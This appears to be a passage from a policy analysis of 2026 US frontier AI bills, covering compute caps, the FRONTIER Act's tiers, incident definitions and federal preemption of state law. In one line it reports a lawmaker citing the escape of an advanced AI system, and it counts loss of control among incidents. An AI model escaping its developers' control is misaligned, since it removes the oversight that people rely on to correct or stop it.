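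That may be right, but better algorithms alone wouldn't be enough at the rates used earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves about 2.4-fold in six months, so a new model just under 10^25 would match a six-month-old model trained with 2.4 × 10^25. The leading models are probably well above that. Distillation could make up the difference. If it cuts the compute needed by another factor of ten, the small model would match an old one trained with 2.4 × 10^26. The bill therefore needs to specify whether a company may distil a new model into a small one during the delay, and then use the small model for research.

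**Who gains from a percentage cap.** Mowshowitz answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that both bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for AB 1's evaluators but less so for a percentage cap, which favours companies with many customers.

Suppose again that the cap is 40%. An established company that already uses 60% of its chips for customers and safety would not have to change anything. A new laboratory that has spent $2 billion and sells nothing might use 90% of its chips for research. It would have to leave more than half of those research chips idle or find another use for them. The established company could also expand its research by buying more chips for customers. Capping the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would avoid both problems,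 but the cap would need frequent updating.

### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, combines transparency and reporting duties like those in state laws with a three-year block on state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

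In July the same sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the tier below. Revenue and spending include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

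| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or started training, a model with over 10^26 operations | A report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

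The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. The verification organisation has a harder job because it must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a simple calculation, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $50 billion. Many people would find that risk unacceptable, and an agency writing the detailed rules would probably have to limit the probability of catastrophe as well.

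The bill's definition of an incident is clearly better than California's. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count even if nobody is hurt. But the definition still covers only models above 10^26 operations, which would exclude many of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This would give companies some protection against another improvised intervention like the export controls of June 2026, although officials could still cite a different national-security reason.

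In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

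Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were discussing a law that would make companies show that they take reasonable precautions. Stan reports that this draft would also displace state AI laws.

None of these is close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The bill lapses on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

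### How a floor becomes a ceiling

If a federal AI law preempts state law, its duties become the most that any state can require. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 15 days and preempted state rules, California could no longer require them within 24 hours. The federal minimum wage is different because states can require employers to pay more.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, and laws that protect minors. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it covers duties already in force. The table gives one reading of how the two House proposals would affect California, and a court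 might read them differently.

| California provision | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and incident reports | Probably displaced | Displaced for three years |
| AB 1's embedded evaluators | Probably displaced | Displaced for three years |
| AB 1's orders to suspend a model | May survive | Displaced for three years |
| SB 27's cap on research compute | May survive | Displaced for three years |
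| SB 27's monthly reports | Probably displaced | Displaced for three years |

The FRONTIER Act might displace California's mildest duties but not its strictest, the cap on research, because that cap isn't about transparency, auditing or reporting. The sponsors published their bill in July, before SB 27 existed, and would probably close that gap.

**Why sceptics accept the bargain.** Suppose each state law costs a company $3 million a year and it expects ten states to pass one. A federal law that replaces them all and costs $12 million a year is four times as expensive as any one of them, but it saves the company $18 million a year. The real saving is smaller because the three existing state laws share much of their text. Protection against future laws now matters more. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance that California will pass limits that cost it $500 million a year, removing that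 chance is worth about $150 million a year.

Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act give reasons for it that a sceptic of regulation can accept. Representative Scott Franklin said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the Act focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

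Another argument for preemption is democratic. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so a California limit on research would slow the development of products that Texans use, even though Texans cannot vote for California's legislators.

Preemption is much worse for the public if the federal law goes out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. It would have to consider better algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. The agency could do nothing about capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations, and states couldn't impose the preempted duties on the developers of those models either.

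The one-way power reassures people who fear that a small law will grow, since no official could extend the law to start-ups. The duties could still grow, because the agency would review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year.

Congress could keep the national standard and reduce the risk of neglect by making preemption conditional:

> No State may regulate a subject covered by this Act unless the agency has missed this Act's deadline for completing its latest review of that subject, including its review of whether to lower any threshold.

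Companies would then have a reason to want the agency to finish its work on time. The draft's three-year limit also protects the public, but less precisely, because states would have to wait out the three years even if the federal definition failed in the first.

### Did the first law cause the later ones?

Many of the supposedly new duties predate SB 53. In 2024, a California Assembly committee proposed adding yearly outside audits to SB 1047 and letting an agency update the bill's definition of a covered model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. By July 2025, SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

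AB 1 restores much of this in a stronger form. Mowshowitz supports AB 1 because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", so some supporters of the small law did want a larger one.

Some of the growth also came before the Hugging Face attack. Illinois enacted its yearly audit requirement on July 6, and the attack became public later that month. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published their first draft in June. These examples best support the view that a small law becomes the starting point for a larger one. New York is a counterexample, because it replaced a more demanding law with California's text.

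But SB 53 can't have been necessary for any of this, because politicians who want stronger rules can evidently act without a small law to build on. California's Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when the state had no frontier AI law, and only Newsom's veto stopped it. In June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any frontier statute.

More people wanted them in 2026. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the escape of an advanced AI system that same week. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He says he changed his mind because AI might begin to improve itself within a year.

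SB 27's limits on research have no real counterpart in SB 1047 or SB 53. They are a response to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and that evidence would exist even if companies did not have to publish safety frameworks.

The wording of SB 53 contributed to AB 1. Its definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the first major case, which made an amendment almost unavoidable and gave legislators an occasion to add AB 1's other provisions. With a broader definition, legislators would have had one less reason to reopen the law, but they would probably still have proposed evaluators and emergency orders.

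So far, the people who called SB 53 too weak have been more accurate, at least on incident reporting. Those who expected the law to grow were right about the direction, but events explain the speed and most of the scale of that growth. Their prediction also depends on bills that neither house has voted on and that a new governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign.
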